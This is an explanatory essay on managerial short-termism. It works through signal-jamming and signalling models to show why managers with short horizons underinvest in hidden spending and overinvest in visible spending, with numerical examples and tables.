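# How short horizons push firms to overspend on visible projects and underspend on hidden ones

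## What investors can see, and why managers care about today's price

Managerial short-termism, also called managerial myopia, is the tendency of managers to raise their firm's current share price at the expense of its long-term value. Economists in corporate finance and accounting have modeled it formally since the 1980s. The best-known result is that short-termism leads firms to invest too little in projects that pay off slowly. It can also lead them to invest too much, depending largely on what investors can observe about the spending.

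Most of these models have the same skeleton. A manager knows more about the firm than investors do, and part of the manager's reward depends on the share price before the results of today's spending are in. Jiang (2025), in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*, a set of lectures at Duke University, lays the events out over three dates. At date 0 the manager learns something private about the firm's prospects and decides how much to spend. At date 1 investors, who know less, set a share price. At date 2 the results arrive and everyone can see what the firm is worth. The manager picks the spending level that maximises

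w × E[P] + (1 − w) × E[V]

where P is the price at date 1, V is the firm's eventual value, and E[ ] stands for the manager's expectation. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. A manager with w = 0 cares only about eventual value, and a manager with w = 1 cares only about today's price. A short horizon means a high w.

Economists judge the manager's choice against the first best, the spending level the manager would choose if investors knew everything the manager knows. At that level, the last dollar of spending brings in one dollar of expected returns. Underinvestment is spending below the first best, and overinvestment is spending above it. This standard covers only value to the firm's owners, not benefits or harms to anyone else.

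A short horizon does no damage on its own. Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, give the example of two companies, each considering adding $100 million to its research and development (R&D) budget. Both managers expect the money to bring in $300 million of extra profit, a net gain of $200 million. Company A's shareholders understand the project as well as the manager does, so the company's market value rises by $200 million as soon as they hear of it. The manager's objective rises by 200w + 200(1 − w), which is 200 whatever w is, so even a manager who plans to sell every share tomorrow will approve the project.

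Company B's shareholders see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million. They cannot tell whether the money went into a good project or the existing business weakened, so they could reasonably mark the price down. Froot and colleagues don't say how far the price would fall, but suppose it falls by $300 million because investors fear that part of the drop in earnings will last. The manager's objective then changes by −300w + 200(1 − w), or 200 − 500w. If w is above 0.4, the change is negative, and the manager turns down a project worth $200 million to the owners.

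Jiang makes the general point that spending departs from the first best only if w, the weight on today's price, is positive and the manager knows something investors don't. If investors know what the manager knows, the manager's forecast of the price is the same as the manager's forecast of the value, so the weights cancel. If w is zero, the price drops out of the manager's objective.

### Where the weight on today's price comes from

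The standard account of w comes from Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), whose model underlies most later work on hidden cuts in investment. In the model, managers own shares in their firm, and in each period they sell a fraction w of those shares at the market price and keep the rest. Stein assumes this to keep the mathematics simple, and lists several real circumstances that would have the same effect.

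One reason managers care about today's price is the threat of takeover. A manager may want to hold shares for the long run, but a bidder could force a sale at the market price, and w can stand for the probability of that happening. Stein developed this idea a year earlier in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988). If shareholders are poorly informed, a temporary dip in earnings can leave the shares undervalued and make a takeover on bad terms more likely. Froot and colleagues report that roughly 10% of the Fortune 500 changed hands during the 1980s in deals that began as hostile bids, while Germany had virtually no such bids and Japan very few.

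A firm that must sell new shares to fund its plans also has reason to watch the share price. The lower the price, the larger the stake existing owners give up to raise the same amount. Firms with plenty of cash face less of this pressure, which is why Stein treats a lack of financial slack as a rise in w. Reliance on share issues varies across countries and over time. According to Froot and colleagues, American companies issued new equity worth an average of 0.82% of GDP a year between 1982 and 1985, against about 0.2% in Japan and Germany. In 1986–88 the average was 0.6% in both America and Germany, and 0.4% in Japan.

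Pay is another reason managers care about today's price. The median chief executive in the S&P 500 received $17.7 million in 2025, and the median value of stock awards was $10.9 million, according to Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*, an annual pay study that the data firm Equilar runs with the Associated Press. Large stock awards do not by themselves imply a high w, which depends on how much the executive means to sell soon. An executive who cannot sell for ten years has every reason to care about the tenth year. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, therefore measure price concern by the shares and options that are due to vest, or become the executive's own, in a given period. Boards set most of those dates years earlier, so the timing is unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities.

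Long-term incentive plans give a rough idea of managers' horizons. Tonello, in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, reports that nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies used total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) as a measure in such plans in 2025. Nearly 85% of companies in the broader Russell 3000 index measured performance over three years. About 12% of S&P 500 companies used one-year periods, which were most common in information technology. Three years may be ample for a marketing campaign but far too short for a ten-year research programme, so the same pay plan can give a manager a low w for one project and a high w for another.

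Even a manager who only wants to serve shareholders can have a positive w, because shareholders need cash before the firm's value is fully known. Kanodia (2006), in *Accounting Disclosure and Real Effects*, observes that companies almost never liquidate and distribute what is left. Investors collect most of their gains by selling shares, so their returns depend on the path of prices, and a firm acting for them has to consider how the market will price its decisions.

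How soon shareholders sell is hard to measure. Turnover on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 12% a year in 1960 to 73% in 1987, then fell to 52% in 1989. The 1989 rate implies an average holding period of about two years, but Froot and colleagues warn that this average can mislead. If a tenth of a company's shares changes hands five times a year and the rest never trade, turnover is 50%, yet most of the owners have a very long horizon and management will probably listen to them.

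A high w is not in itself a sign of bad management. Michael Jensen, whom Stein set out to answer, argued in 1986 that managers go wrong when they care too little about the share price, and that pressure from the capital market stops them wasting money. Stein grants that such pressure does good as well as harm, and Froot and colleagues think that chasing a high share price at any horizon is better than building an empire. They disagree with Jensen only about spending whose worth investors cannot check, where the same pressure may lead managers to cut good projects along with bad ones.

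### Unseen amounts and unseen productivity

Investors may not know how much a firm spends on something, or they may not know how productive the spending is, and these two kinds of ignorance have different consequences.

Stein notes that outsiders can easily identify spending on tangible assets, such as a new factory. But they may not know how much the factory will earn. The manager, who has seen the order book and the engineering reports, probably has a better idea.

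Stein also gives the example of a firm that temporarily assigns more staff to looking after its clients. The firm expects the extra attention to win loyalty and future business, so in economic terms it is an investment. But the cost appears in the accounts among ordinary operating expenses, so to an outsider the business just looks more expensive to run. Investors might know that client service is profitable in that industry and still have no idea how much of it the firm is buying. Spending is hidden even more completely when a company charges less than it could to gain market share. The company is investing the revenue it gives up, and that amount doesn't appear anywhere in its accounts.

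R&D falls somewhere between the two. Accounting conventions separate it from other expenses, but often incompletely. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, point out that companies may include R&D in broader cost lines, and cite Ford's 2024 annual report, which puts most engineering, research and development expense under cost of sales. When a company does publish a complete R&D figure, investors learn the amount but, as Froot and colleagues observe, still cannot tell good research projects from bad ones.

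Publishing a budget therefore makes hidden spending visible without revealing how productive it is, and this may not bring the firm any closer to the first best. Jiang cautions that giving investors more information does not reliably help unless it reveals the manager's private knowledge, because removing one obstacle while others remain can make matters worse. For example, a disclosure rule that corrects underinvestment might cause overinvestment.

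### Signal-jamming and signalling

The models assume a rational market, in which investors set the price equal to their best forecast of the firm's value, given everything they can observe and everything they understand about the manager's incentives. Their forecasts can be wrong, but not consistently too high or too low. Stein notes that irrational traders can also cause short-termism, even when managers and investors have the same information, but his own model does not include them.

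Managers may try to fool investors even in a rational market, where they cannot systematically succeed. Many economists once thought managers would not bother, but that doesn't follow when each side has to act on its expectations of the other. In an equilibrium, investors correctly anticipate what the manager will do, and the manager, taking their expectations as given, has no reason to do anything else. An equilibrium can be wasteful, since its definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for anybody.

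One form of this waste is signal-jamming, in which the manager takes a hidden action to improve a figure that investors use to judge the firm. The manager of the service company, for example, quietly trims client coverage, which raises this quarter's earnings. Investors are not fooled, because they expect the trimming and discount the earnings accordingly. But a manager who stopped trimming would report lower earnings and still face the same discount, so in Stein's equilibrium the cuts continue. This does not require the manager to know more than investors about the firm's underlying profitability. In Stein's model neither can observe it directly, and the manager's only private information is the action taken.

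In signalling, the secret is something the manager knows about the firm before acting. The manager then chooses an action that investors can see because they will draw conclusions from it. Jiang traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 described workers using their education to show employers a talent that employers could not observe. Education is convincing only if it is easier for talented workers to get than for everyone else. Similarly, a firm with excellent prospects might build a bigger factory than it needs because a firm with poor prospects would find it too costly to copy.

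Stein regards the two mechanisms as complementary, since a firm with little hidden spending may still have private knowledge to signal, and vice versa. He is slightly more pessimistic about signal-jamming because, in equilibrium, the firm bears a cost and investors learn nothing new. Signalling is also costly, but investors learn something from it, and more accurate prices may direct money to better uses.

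Accounting theorists teach a rule of thumb that links these mechanisms to whether firms invest too little or too much. Jiang tells students that a firm usually underinvests when investors know what the investment returns but cannot see the manager's choice, or see it only through a noisy report. The firm usually overinvests when investors see the choice exactly but do not know the private circumstances that determine its payoff. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) had already made the same distinction between not seeing how much a firm invests and not seeing how productive the investment is.

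Jiang adds that the answer depends on the details of each model, and there are exceptions. Aghamolla and colleagues study firms that have just suffered a bad shock. Investors see these firms' total earnings, but not how much they invest or how productive that investment is. Managers cut investment to raise earnings if they know the trouble will pass, and investors rightly read the higher earnings as a sign of strength. Here, signalling leads to underinvestment. Stein cites an older argument by Merton Miller and Kevin Rock that firms underinvest because they signal their health through dividends. In both models, spending less improves the figure that investors watch.

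## Why managers cut spending that investors cannot see

A small example shows why a short horizon leads managers to cut hidden spending. Let S be the amount of hidden spending, measured by the value it adds to the firm in millions of dollars, and suppose it costs S²/2, also in millions. Each increase in S costs more than the last because the best opportunities run out. Raising S from 0 to 0.1 costs $5,000, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 costs $95,000, and either step adds $100,000 of value. Further spending adds more than it costs until S reaches 1, the first best, where the firm gains $1 million of value at a cost of $500,000.

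Investors cannot see S, so they price the firm on what they expect S to be, written Ŝ. The firm pays for the project out of its cash and hands the rest to shareholders before any shares change hands, so the cost counts in full whatever w is. Investors can't work out S from the size of the payout, because they don't know how much cash the firm had to begin with. The manager maximises

wŜ + (1 − w)S − S²/2

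The manager cannot influence Ŝ, because investors cannot react to spending they don't see. One more unit of spending therefore brings the manager only 1 − w and costs S at the margin, so the manager stops at S = 1 − w. In *Module 5*, Jiang works through the extreme case in which the manager cares only about today's price (w = 1) and spends nothing.

The owners lose w²/2 compared with the first best. If w is 0.2, the manager spends 0.8 and the owners lose $20,000 of a possible $500,000 gain, or 4%. If w is 0.5, they lose 25%. A slightly short horizon does little harm because the manager first cuts the spending that was barely worth doing.

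Investors know the manager's incentives, so they correctly expect S = 0.8 when w = 0.2. The following table gives the manager's payoff for that value of w.

| | Investors expect 1 | Investors expect 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager spends 1 | $500,000 | $460,000 |
| Manager spends 0.8 | $520,000 | $480,000 |

The manager gains $20,000 by spending 0.8 instead of 1, whatever investors expect, and so ends up with $480,000. The manager would rather have the $500,000 but can't credibly promise to spend 1, because if investors believed the promise, the manager would gain by breaking it.

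Better information about the project's results can reduce the problem, even if S itself stays hidden. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors’ Information and Corporate Investment*, study a more general model in which investors receive an early signal of the project's future cash flow. That cash flow depends partly on luck, so a good signal tells investors something new and the price rises. Extra spending also improves the signal, which gives the manager some credit for it in today's price. If everyone sees the signal and there is no discounting, the model implies

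S = 1 − w(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in cash flow that the signal predicts. A useless signal leaves S at 1 − w, and a perfect one restores the first best. The improvement is only half as large if a single trader has the signal, because that trader buys and sells cautiously to avoid giving the information away. The signal must also match the project. Good forecasts of cash flow over the next two years do nothing for a project that will pay off in ten.

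### Borrowing from next year's earnings

In the simple example, cutting S saves money but doesn't raise the share price. Stein studies a case where managers are more tempted to cut, because a hidden cut raises current earnings, which investors use to forecast future earnings.

In the model, a firm's natural earnings are what it would earn if the manager never gave up a worthwhile investment. These earnings can change permanently, as when the firm gains a regular customer, or temporarily, as when it gets a large one-off order. Neither the manager nor investors can tell how much of this year's figure will last.

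The manager can add to this year's earnings by "borrowing" an amount b from next year's. There is no lender. The manager skips an investment, or sells an asset too early, which raises this year's earnings by b and lowers next year's by a larger amount, c(b). Reported earnings are therefore

natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

When managers borrow from next year's earnings by cutting investment, they give up the least valuable investments first. If shareholders require a return of r, the first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r next year, and each further dollar costs more. Economists write the cost of the last dollar as c′(b), where b is the amount borrowed, so c′(0) = 1 + r. The efficient choice is to borrow nothing, because any borrowing means passing up investments that return more than r.

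Managers can borrow from future profits by cutting client service or by raising prices that the firm had kept low to gain market share. Stein also gives an example in which a manager borrows by cutting the price. A company with a monopoly on a durable good should hold its price through a temporary fall in demand and accept lower sales, but a manager who wants smooth profits may lower it.

Outsiders can easily mistake borrowing from future profits for good management. Stein cites Steven Kaplan's finding that firms tend to reduce both costs and investment after a leveraged buyout, a takeover funded mostly with debt. The cuts may have removed waste, but profit margins would rise in much the same way if the firm also stopped underpricing to gain market share.

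### What investors infer and how the manager responds

Investors see reported earnings but not b, the amount the manager borrows. They infer b from the manager's incentives, then subtract it from reported earnings and add back c(b) to get the firm's natural earnings. They forecast future natural earnings as a weighted average of current and past natural earnings, with a weight of α₀ on the current year.

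The size of α₀ depends on how much of the movement in earnings tends to last. If k is the variance of the permanent changes divided by the variance of the transitory ones, then

α₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

Investors rely on the long-run record when most of the movement is temporary, and k and α₀ are then both close to zero. If most of it is permanent, old figures soon go out of date and α₀ approaches 1. An α₀ of 0.1 means the typical temporary swing is about 9.5 times as large as the typical permanent change.

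Suppose α₀ is 0.1 and earnings are $1 higher than investors expected. Investors then raise their earnings forecast for every future year by 10 cents. At a required return of 10%, 10 cents a year forever is worth $1 today, so the share price rises by $1. In general, each dollar of unexpected earnings raises the share price by α₀/r dollars, where r is the required return.

The firm pays out each year's earnings as a dividend, after which the manager sells a fraction w of the shares and keeps the rest. Call this year's earnings e₁, next year's e₂ and the price P. Borrowing today has no effect on natural earnings and no direct effect on any later year, so the manager maximises

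e₁ + wP + (1 − w)e₂/(1 + r)

An extra dollar of borrowing raises e₁ by 1 and P by α₀/r, and lowers e₂ by c′(b). The manager keeps borrowing until the gain equals the loss:

1 + wα₀/r = (1 − w)c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's main result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − w)] × [1 + wα₀/r]

The hurdle rate, the lowest return at which the manager will invest, is c′(b) − 1. If w is zero, it equals r, as it should. If w is positive, it is above r for two reasons. The manager sells some shares before the cost of the cut arrives, as in the simple example, which accounts for the 1 − w in the formula. The cut also raises the price at which the manager sells, which accounts for wα₀/r.

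If r = 0.10, w = 0.2 and α₀ = 0.1, then (1 + r)/(1 − w) is 1.375 and 1 + wα₀/r is 1.2. Their product, c′(b), is 1.65, so the manager demands a return of 65% when 10% would be efficient.

To check this, suppose the manager owns all the shares (with a smaller holding, the manager's gains and losses shrink in proportion). Cutting $1 from a project that returns 65% adds $1 to this year's dividend. It also adds $1 to the share price, and the manager collects 20 cents of that by selling a fifth of the shares, for a total gain of $1.20. Next year's earnings fall by $1.65, and the manager bears 80% of that loss, or $1.32, which is worth $1.20 today. The gain equals the loss, so the manager is indifferent to cutting this project and will cut any project that returns less than 65%.

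The hurdle rate rises quickly with both w and α₀. The table keeps r at 10%.

| Weight on today's price (w) | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.1 | α₀ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 34% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 65% | 120% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 157% | 303% |

The model probably overstates these rates, some of which are implausibly high for a real company. Stein's manager sells some shares now, acting as if the rest will never be sold, but sells more a year later. Stein admits that this is inconsistent and suggests imagining a succession of managers instead. A single manager who planned ahead would borrow less, because he would also worry about next year's share price, which will fall when the cost of the borrowing shows up in earnings.

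A high hurdle rate also does not necessarily cause a large loss. Raising the hurdle from 10% to 65% costs a firm's owners very little if the firm has few hidden projects with returns in that range. The projects that outsiders hear about have cleared the hurdle, so they must be very good. Stein therefore argues that a rise in the share price on news of an investment is not evidence that managers invest enough.

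### Why managers stay trapped

The size of the cuts and the earnings they lose depend on how quickly c′(b) rises. Suppose the firm's least valuable hidden project returns 10%, and each further $1 million of cuts raises the return on the next project by five percentage points. The manager then cuts $11 million a year, stopping when the next project would return 65%. The lost projects would have returned 37.5% on average, so the cuts reduce the following year's earnings by about $15.1 million.

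In equilibrium, the manager cuts spending to raise reported earnings but ends up lowering them. Every year the firm gains $11 million from new cuts and loses $15.1 million from last year's cuts, so it reports $4.1 million less than it would if the manager had never cut spending. Investors understand this and add the $4.1 million back when they estimate natural earnings.

Now suppose the manager stops making these cuts. This year's earnings fall by $11 million, because last year's cuts still reduce earnings and no new cuts offset the loss. Investors can't see that the manager has stopped, so they assume the usual cuts were made and conclude that natural earnings have dropped by $11 million. With α₀ at 0.1, they lower their forecast for every future year by $1.1 million, and the firm's market value falls by $11 million.

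The owners as a whole would gain from stopping the cuts. They would give up $11 million now for $15.1 million next year, which is worth $13.75 million today. But the manager has to sell a fifth of the shares at the lower price. Counting again as if the manager owned everything, stopping costs $11 million in dividends and $2.2 million on the shares sold, and returns only 80% of $13.75 million, or $11 million. The manager would be $2.2 million worse off, so keeps cutting.

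Even if investors took reported earnings at face value, the manager would still gain by cutting the same $11 million, and the cut would then fool them. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Stein adapted the argument from an earlier version of Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which is about careers. A worker's output depends on talent, effort and luck, but employers see only the output, so the worker puts in extra effort to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it when they judge talent. Anyone who slackened would therefore look untalented, so the worker has to keep up the extra effort, a situation Holmstrom likens to a rat race.

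Signal-jamming can be useful or harmful, depending on the hidden action. In Holmstrom's model, the action is work, which the worker would otherwise have no reason to do because he is paid in advance, and in the long run he never does more than the efficient amount. In Stein's model, the action destroys value from the start. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) describes an established firm that acts to lower a new rival's profits, because the rival is unsure of its own prospects and uses current profits to decide whether to stay in the market.

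Other theories of short-termism rely on managers knowing more than investors. According to Michigan Ross' *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, M.P. Narayanan's 1985 model depends on the manager having private information, and its bias towards quick results is stronger in less experienced managers and weaker under longer contracts. The model of Aghamolla and colleagues also relies on private information. It predicts that managers with strong earnings before investment have less need to cut, whereas in Stein's model the manager borrows the same amount in good years and bad.

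### When current earnings predict little

Michael Jensen cited young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech as evidence against the short-termism theory, because investors valued them highly even though they invested heavily and lost money. Stein replies that investors could learn little about these companies' future from their current earnings, because it depended on products they hadn't yet developed. One money manager told him that analysts joked about not worrying about high-tech start-ups' current earnings until they turned positive. In the model, α₀ is low for such a firm, so a manager gains little by raising this year's earnings.

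A low α₀ reduces the distortion but does not remove it. In the worked example, lowering α₀ from 0.1 to zero reduces the hurdle rate from 65% to 37.5%, still well above 10%. At zero, the manager no longer gains from a higher share price but still sells a fifth of the shares before the firm bears the cost of the cuts. A start-up whose founders plan to sell soon could therefore neglect hidden spending even if investors ignored its earnings.

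A young company can still have a high α₀. Holmstrom finds that employers react most strongly to a worker's output early in the worker's career, when they have little else to judge by. The same should hold for a young company that already sells its main product, since one good year could greatly change what investors think of it. Stein's formula leaves this out because it describes a firm that investors have long watched. His exception applies to companies whose current business has little to do with their eventual one.

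Stein uses the same idea to explain why some companies are better off apart. Suppose a mature manufacturer with plenty of cash buys a biotechnology firm that needs it. The biotechnology firm no longer has to sell new shares, which lowers w. But its costs now reduce the parent's earnings, which investors take seriously, and the parent's managers may cut its research to raise them. The merger could lead to more hidden cuts or fewer, depending on which effect is larger.

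Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, may have been responding to this problem when it set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. The deals usually gave Analog the right to buy control later or to use the firms' inventions, so the potential benefits were similar to those of in-house research. But Analog recorded each stake at cost, and the small firms' losses did not reduce its earnings. By the end of 1984, it had invested more than $28 million in over a dozen ventures.

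In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced Analog to include the ventures' expenses in its own results, where they averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. Its venture investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987. In-house R&D grew throughout, both in dollars and as a share of sales. The timing fits Stein's theory, but Analog is only one company. Stein also notes that Analog reported the venture expenses separately, which should have made investors less likely to misread them.

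### Spending that investors can see

The argument depends on b being hidden, so it doesn't apply to easily identified assets such as a new factory. Stein expects managers who want a higher share price to cut plant and equipment last.

If investors in the simple example could see S and knew what it was worth, the weights would cancel, as they did for Company A, so the manager would choose S = 1 no matter how short the horizon was.

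With a factory, though, investors may see the cost but not how productive the spending is. A manager who wants a higher share price today may then build a factory that is too big.

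## Why managers overspend when the amount is visible but its productivity is not

Investors know that firms with good prospects tend to build bigger factories, so they treat a large new factory as good news and the share price rises. A manager who cares about today's price therefore has a reason to keep adding capacity even when the extra capacity will earn less than it costs.

Earlier work on short horizons mostly predicted underinvestment. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, managers know more than the market about a long-run project and care about both the short-term and long-term share price. The firm still invests too little if investors cannot observe how much it invests, but it invests too much if they can observe the amount and not its productivity.

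The idea that capital spending can be a signal is older. Trueman (1986), in *The Relationship between the Level of Capital Expenditures and Firm Value*, considered a firm that has to raise outside money for a project and whose managers know more about the project's likely return than investors do. Economists had already shown that managers might reveal such knowledge through financial variables. Trueman asked whether they could also reveal it through the amount they invest in the project.

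*The Role of Capital Expenditures in Signalling Firm Value*, a working paper from UCLA, considers a similar problem for an entrepreneur who initially owns the whole firm. Investors can learn everything the entrepreneur knows from the firm's capital spending. They value the firm more highly the more it spends, but their valuation also depends on how many shares the entrepreneur keeps. Leland and Pyle had earlier linked a larger retained stake to better private news, but that link need not hold when investment is also a signal.

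### How much a firm overspends

Jiang illustrates the result with a simple example. A firm has productivity r, which the manager knows but investors don't. If it makes an investment of size K, it is worth r + K before costs. The investment costs K²/(2r), so a more productive firm can make the same investment for less. With all amounts in millions of dollars, an investment of size 20 costs $10 million if r is 20 and $20 million if r is 10.

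The cost of the last unit is K/r and its benefit is 1, so the first best is K = r.

Investors see the amount of investment, K, which might be the capacity of a new plant. They do not see its full cost, which could include managers' time and disruption to the existing business. If they did, they could use it to work out the investment's productivity, r. Instead they have to infer r from K.

Suppose investors believe that every firm invests b times its productivity, so that K = br, where b is a number still to be found. They then infer that r is K/b, and set the share price at K/b + K. The manager maximises

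w(K/b + K) + (1 − w)(r + K) − K²/(2r)

One more unit of K adds 1 to the firm's true value, and the manager gets the full benefit of that whatever w is. The extra unit also leads investors to raise their estimate of r by 1/b, which is worth w/b to the manager. This second gain is the signalling premium, the extra private gain from one more unit of visible spending because investors read it as a sign of high productivity. The manager keeps investing until the cost of the last unit, K/r, equals 1 + w/b. The chosen investment is therefore

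K = r(1 + w/b)

Investors are right about the manager's behaviour only if b = 1 + w/b, which rearranges to

b² − b − w = 0

The solution is b = (1 + √(1 + 4w))/2. (The equation has another root, but it is zero or negative, and a stronger firm would not then invest more.)

Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, because firms of different productivity invest different amounts and so reveal their productivity. Investors can work out r exactly by dividing K by b. Every firm still overspends whenever w is above zero, because b is then above 1.

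Jiang solves the textbook case of w = 1, where b is the golden ratio, 1.618. The other rows of the table are illustrative and extend the example to managers who also care about eventual value.

| Weight on today's price (w) | Investment relative to first best (b) | Fall in the firm's net value | Share of the investment's net gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.171 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
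| 0.5 | 1.366 | 4.5% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 1.618 | 12.7% | 38.2% |

The last two columns measure the same loss against different totals. The firm's net value at the first best is 1.5r, but it would be worth r without investing, so the investment contributes only 0.5r.

As with hidden spending, a slightly short horizon does little harm.

### Why weak firms do not imitate strong ones

A weak firm doesn't match a strong firm's investment, even when a large investment would raise its share price. With w = 0.5, a weak firm with r = 10 invests 13.66 in equilibrium, while a strong firm with r = 20 invests 27.32.

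If the weak firm also invested 27.32, investors would mistake it for the strong firm and value it at $47.32 million, though it would be worth only $37.32 million. The manager weights these two figures equally, which gives an average of $42.32 million. Subtracting the investment's cost of $37.32 million leaves a payoff of $5 million, compared with $14.33 million from investing 13.66. Investing 27.32 costs the strong firm only $18.66 million.

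The strong firm's manager would rather invest the first-best amount, 20, and have investors know that r is 20. The table gives the manager's payoff when investors know r and when they don't.

| | Investors know r | Investors infer r from the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Manager invests 20 | $30.00 million | $27.32 million |
| Manager invests 27.32 | $28.66 million | $28.66 million |

If the manager invests 20, investors who don't know r conclude that r is only 14.64, and they undervalue the firm by $5.36 million. Half of that counts in the manager's payoff, a loss of $2.68 million. Overspending costs only $1.34 million, so the manager does better by overspending.

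The pressure to overspend comes mostly from firms that are only slightly weaker. A firm with r = 19.9 would lose little by copying one with r = 20, so the stronger firm has to invest a little more than the weaker one would, and the weaker one faces the same pressure from the firm just below it. If r could only be 10 or 20, the strong firm could invest its first-best 20 without being copied, because the weak firm would get $15 million whether it copied the strong firm or invested its own first-best 10. With only two possible levels of productivity, the strong firm need not overspend if its r is at least 1 + 2w times the weak firm's.

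The formula K = br also assumes that productivity can be as low as zero. If the minimum is instead 10, a firm with r = 10 gains nothing by overspending, because investing 10 cannot make investors think it less productive than it is. Firms just above the minimum still have to set themselves apart, so investment rises steeply as r increases from 10. Jiang shows that this more general problem leads to a differential equation. Solving it for w = 0.5 shows that the minimum substantially reduces overspending only for firms close to it. A firm with r = 11 invests 13.6, or 24% too much, while a firm with r = 20 invests 27.2, almost as much as in the simple formula.

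Almazan, Chen and Titman (2010), in *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices*, a draft on how executives' investments influence employees, point out that overinvesting would be a more efficient way for a strong firm to prove itself than openly wasting money. Excess investment costs a weak firm more than a strong one because the weak firm gets less back, while a wasted dollar costs it no more. A strong firm can therefore deter imitation at a lower cost to itself by overinvesting.

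### When the cost is the same for every firm

In Jiang's example, investors cannot see the full cost of the investment. *Stock Overpricing, Managerial Incentives and Firm Investment* (Zhu, 2025) models an investment of I that costs every firm I²/2, so investors who see I also know its cost. The investment raises the firm's value by I times the firm's productivity, which only the manager knows. The manager sells a fraction w of their shares before the results arrive.

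Zhu lets the actual investment differ at random from what the manager planned. If it follows the plan exactly, the solution is

I = (1 + w) × productivity

The first-best investment equals productivity, so a manager with w = 0.2 overspends by 20%. If investors couldn't see the amount invested, the same manager would choose (1 − w) × productivity and underspend by 20%. In both cases, the owners lose w², or 4%, of the possible gain.

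Overspending on visible projects can therefore do at least as much harm as underspending on hidden ones. At w = 0.5, overspending wastes 25% of the possible gain in Zhu's model but only 13.4% in Jiang's example.

The two differ even more when w is close to 1. In Zhu's model, investment approaches twice the first-best level, where it costs as much as it adds. If w is exactly 1, the signal stops working because the manager cares only about the share price and the cost, and neither depends on the firm's true productivity once investors have seen the investment. A weak firm's manager would do just as well as a strong firm's by investing the same amount. In Jiang's example, the signal still works at w = 1 because weak firms pay more for the same investment.

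### When spending reveals nothing

Bebchuk and Stole considered only separating equilibria. Spiegel and Wilkie (1996), in *Investment in a New Technology as a Signal of Firm Value*, also ask when pooling equilibria arise, in which strong and weak firms invest the same amount, so investors learn nothing from it.

Their firm is a regulated company, such as a telephone company investing in a new service. The manager learns whether demand will be strong or weak and decides how much to invest. Investors see the investment and set the share price. Later everyone learns what demand is, and a regulator sets the price of the service. The investment costs the same whether demand is strong or weak, so, as in Zhu's model, it cannot credibly signal demand if w is 1.

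Spiegel and Wilkie find that separation can fail well before that. Each firm has a critical value of w. Below it, strong firms set themselves apart, but above it there are equilibria in which both kinds of firm invest the same amount.

The worked example is easier to follow if the regulator lets the company keep everything customers are willing to pay. An investment of k then creates a service worth D + 2D√k, where D measures demand. The first best is k = D². Let D be 1 for the weak firm, so its first best is also 1.

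If w is 0.2 and strong demand is at least twice weak demand, no firm overspends. A strong firm with D = 2 can invest its first-best amount, 4, and a weak firm would gain nothing by copying it. The wider the gap in demand, the more a weak firm would lose by investing as much as a strong one.

If w is 0.5 or more, no gap is wide enough for this. A strong firm with D = 2 must then invest about 8, twice its first best, to keep a weak firm from imitating it. If strong and weak demand were equally likely beforehand, the manager would still choose to invest that much, because the payoff is 5.3, compared with at most 4.8 from investing the same amount as a weak firm. If investors were fully informed, the payoff would be 6.

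Now suppose strong demand is only 1.3. To signal its strength, the strong firm would again have to invest about twice its first best, 3.4 instead of 1.7. But investors' average estimate of demand is now 1.15, so the manager would rather be taken for an average firm than invest that much. Both kinds of firm invest the same amount, somewhere between 1.2 and 1.5, so the weak firm invests too much and the strong firm too little. A short horizon can therefore lead a strong firm to underinvest even when investors see exactly how much it spends.

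This result depends on what investors would think if a firm invested an amount they did not expect. Signalling models usually have many equilibria, because almost any behaviour can make sense if investors would think badly enough of a firm that did something else. Theorists rule out some of these equilibria by requiring investors' beliefs to be reasonable, but they disagree about which beliefs count as reasonable.

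Spiegel and Wilkie use a test in which investors who see an unexpected amount ask whether it would be a sensible choice in some other equilibrium, and which firms would prefer that equilibrium. They chose it partly because, unlike some more common tests, it isn't biased against pooling. Under one of the common tests, the strong firm would be more likely to pay to separate even where its manager would prefer to pool. The theory's prediction of when strong firms stop signalling is therefore less certain than its explanation of why they start.

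Under price regulation, investing more to impress investors may not be overspending. A regulator who sets prices after a network is built has little reason to let the company recover costs it can no longer avoid. Companies expect this and invest less than would be best for society, even if investors know everything. If a company with strong demand then invests more to impress investors, it may bring total investment closer to what society needs. Pooling instead leads such a company to invest less, which makes the shortage worse.

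Spiegel and Wilkie find that separation is more likely when the regulator is lenient and when the company could recover more of its investment by using the assets elsewhere. They suggest using changes in a company's market value to tell separation from pooling. If spending separates firms, market value should change when the company invests, but not when the true level of demand later becomes known. If firms pool, it should change only when demand becomes known.

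### Fixing the budget in advance

Managers can signal through spending only if they choose the amount after learning how good the firm's prospects are. If the firm fixes its budget beforehand, outsiders cannot infer anything about those prospects from the amount, and managers cannot gain by raising it.

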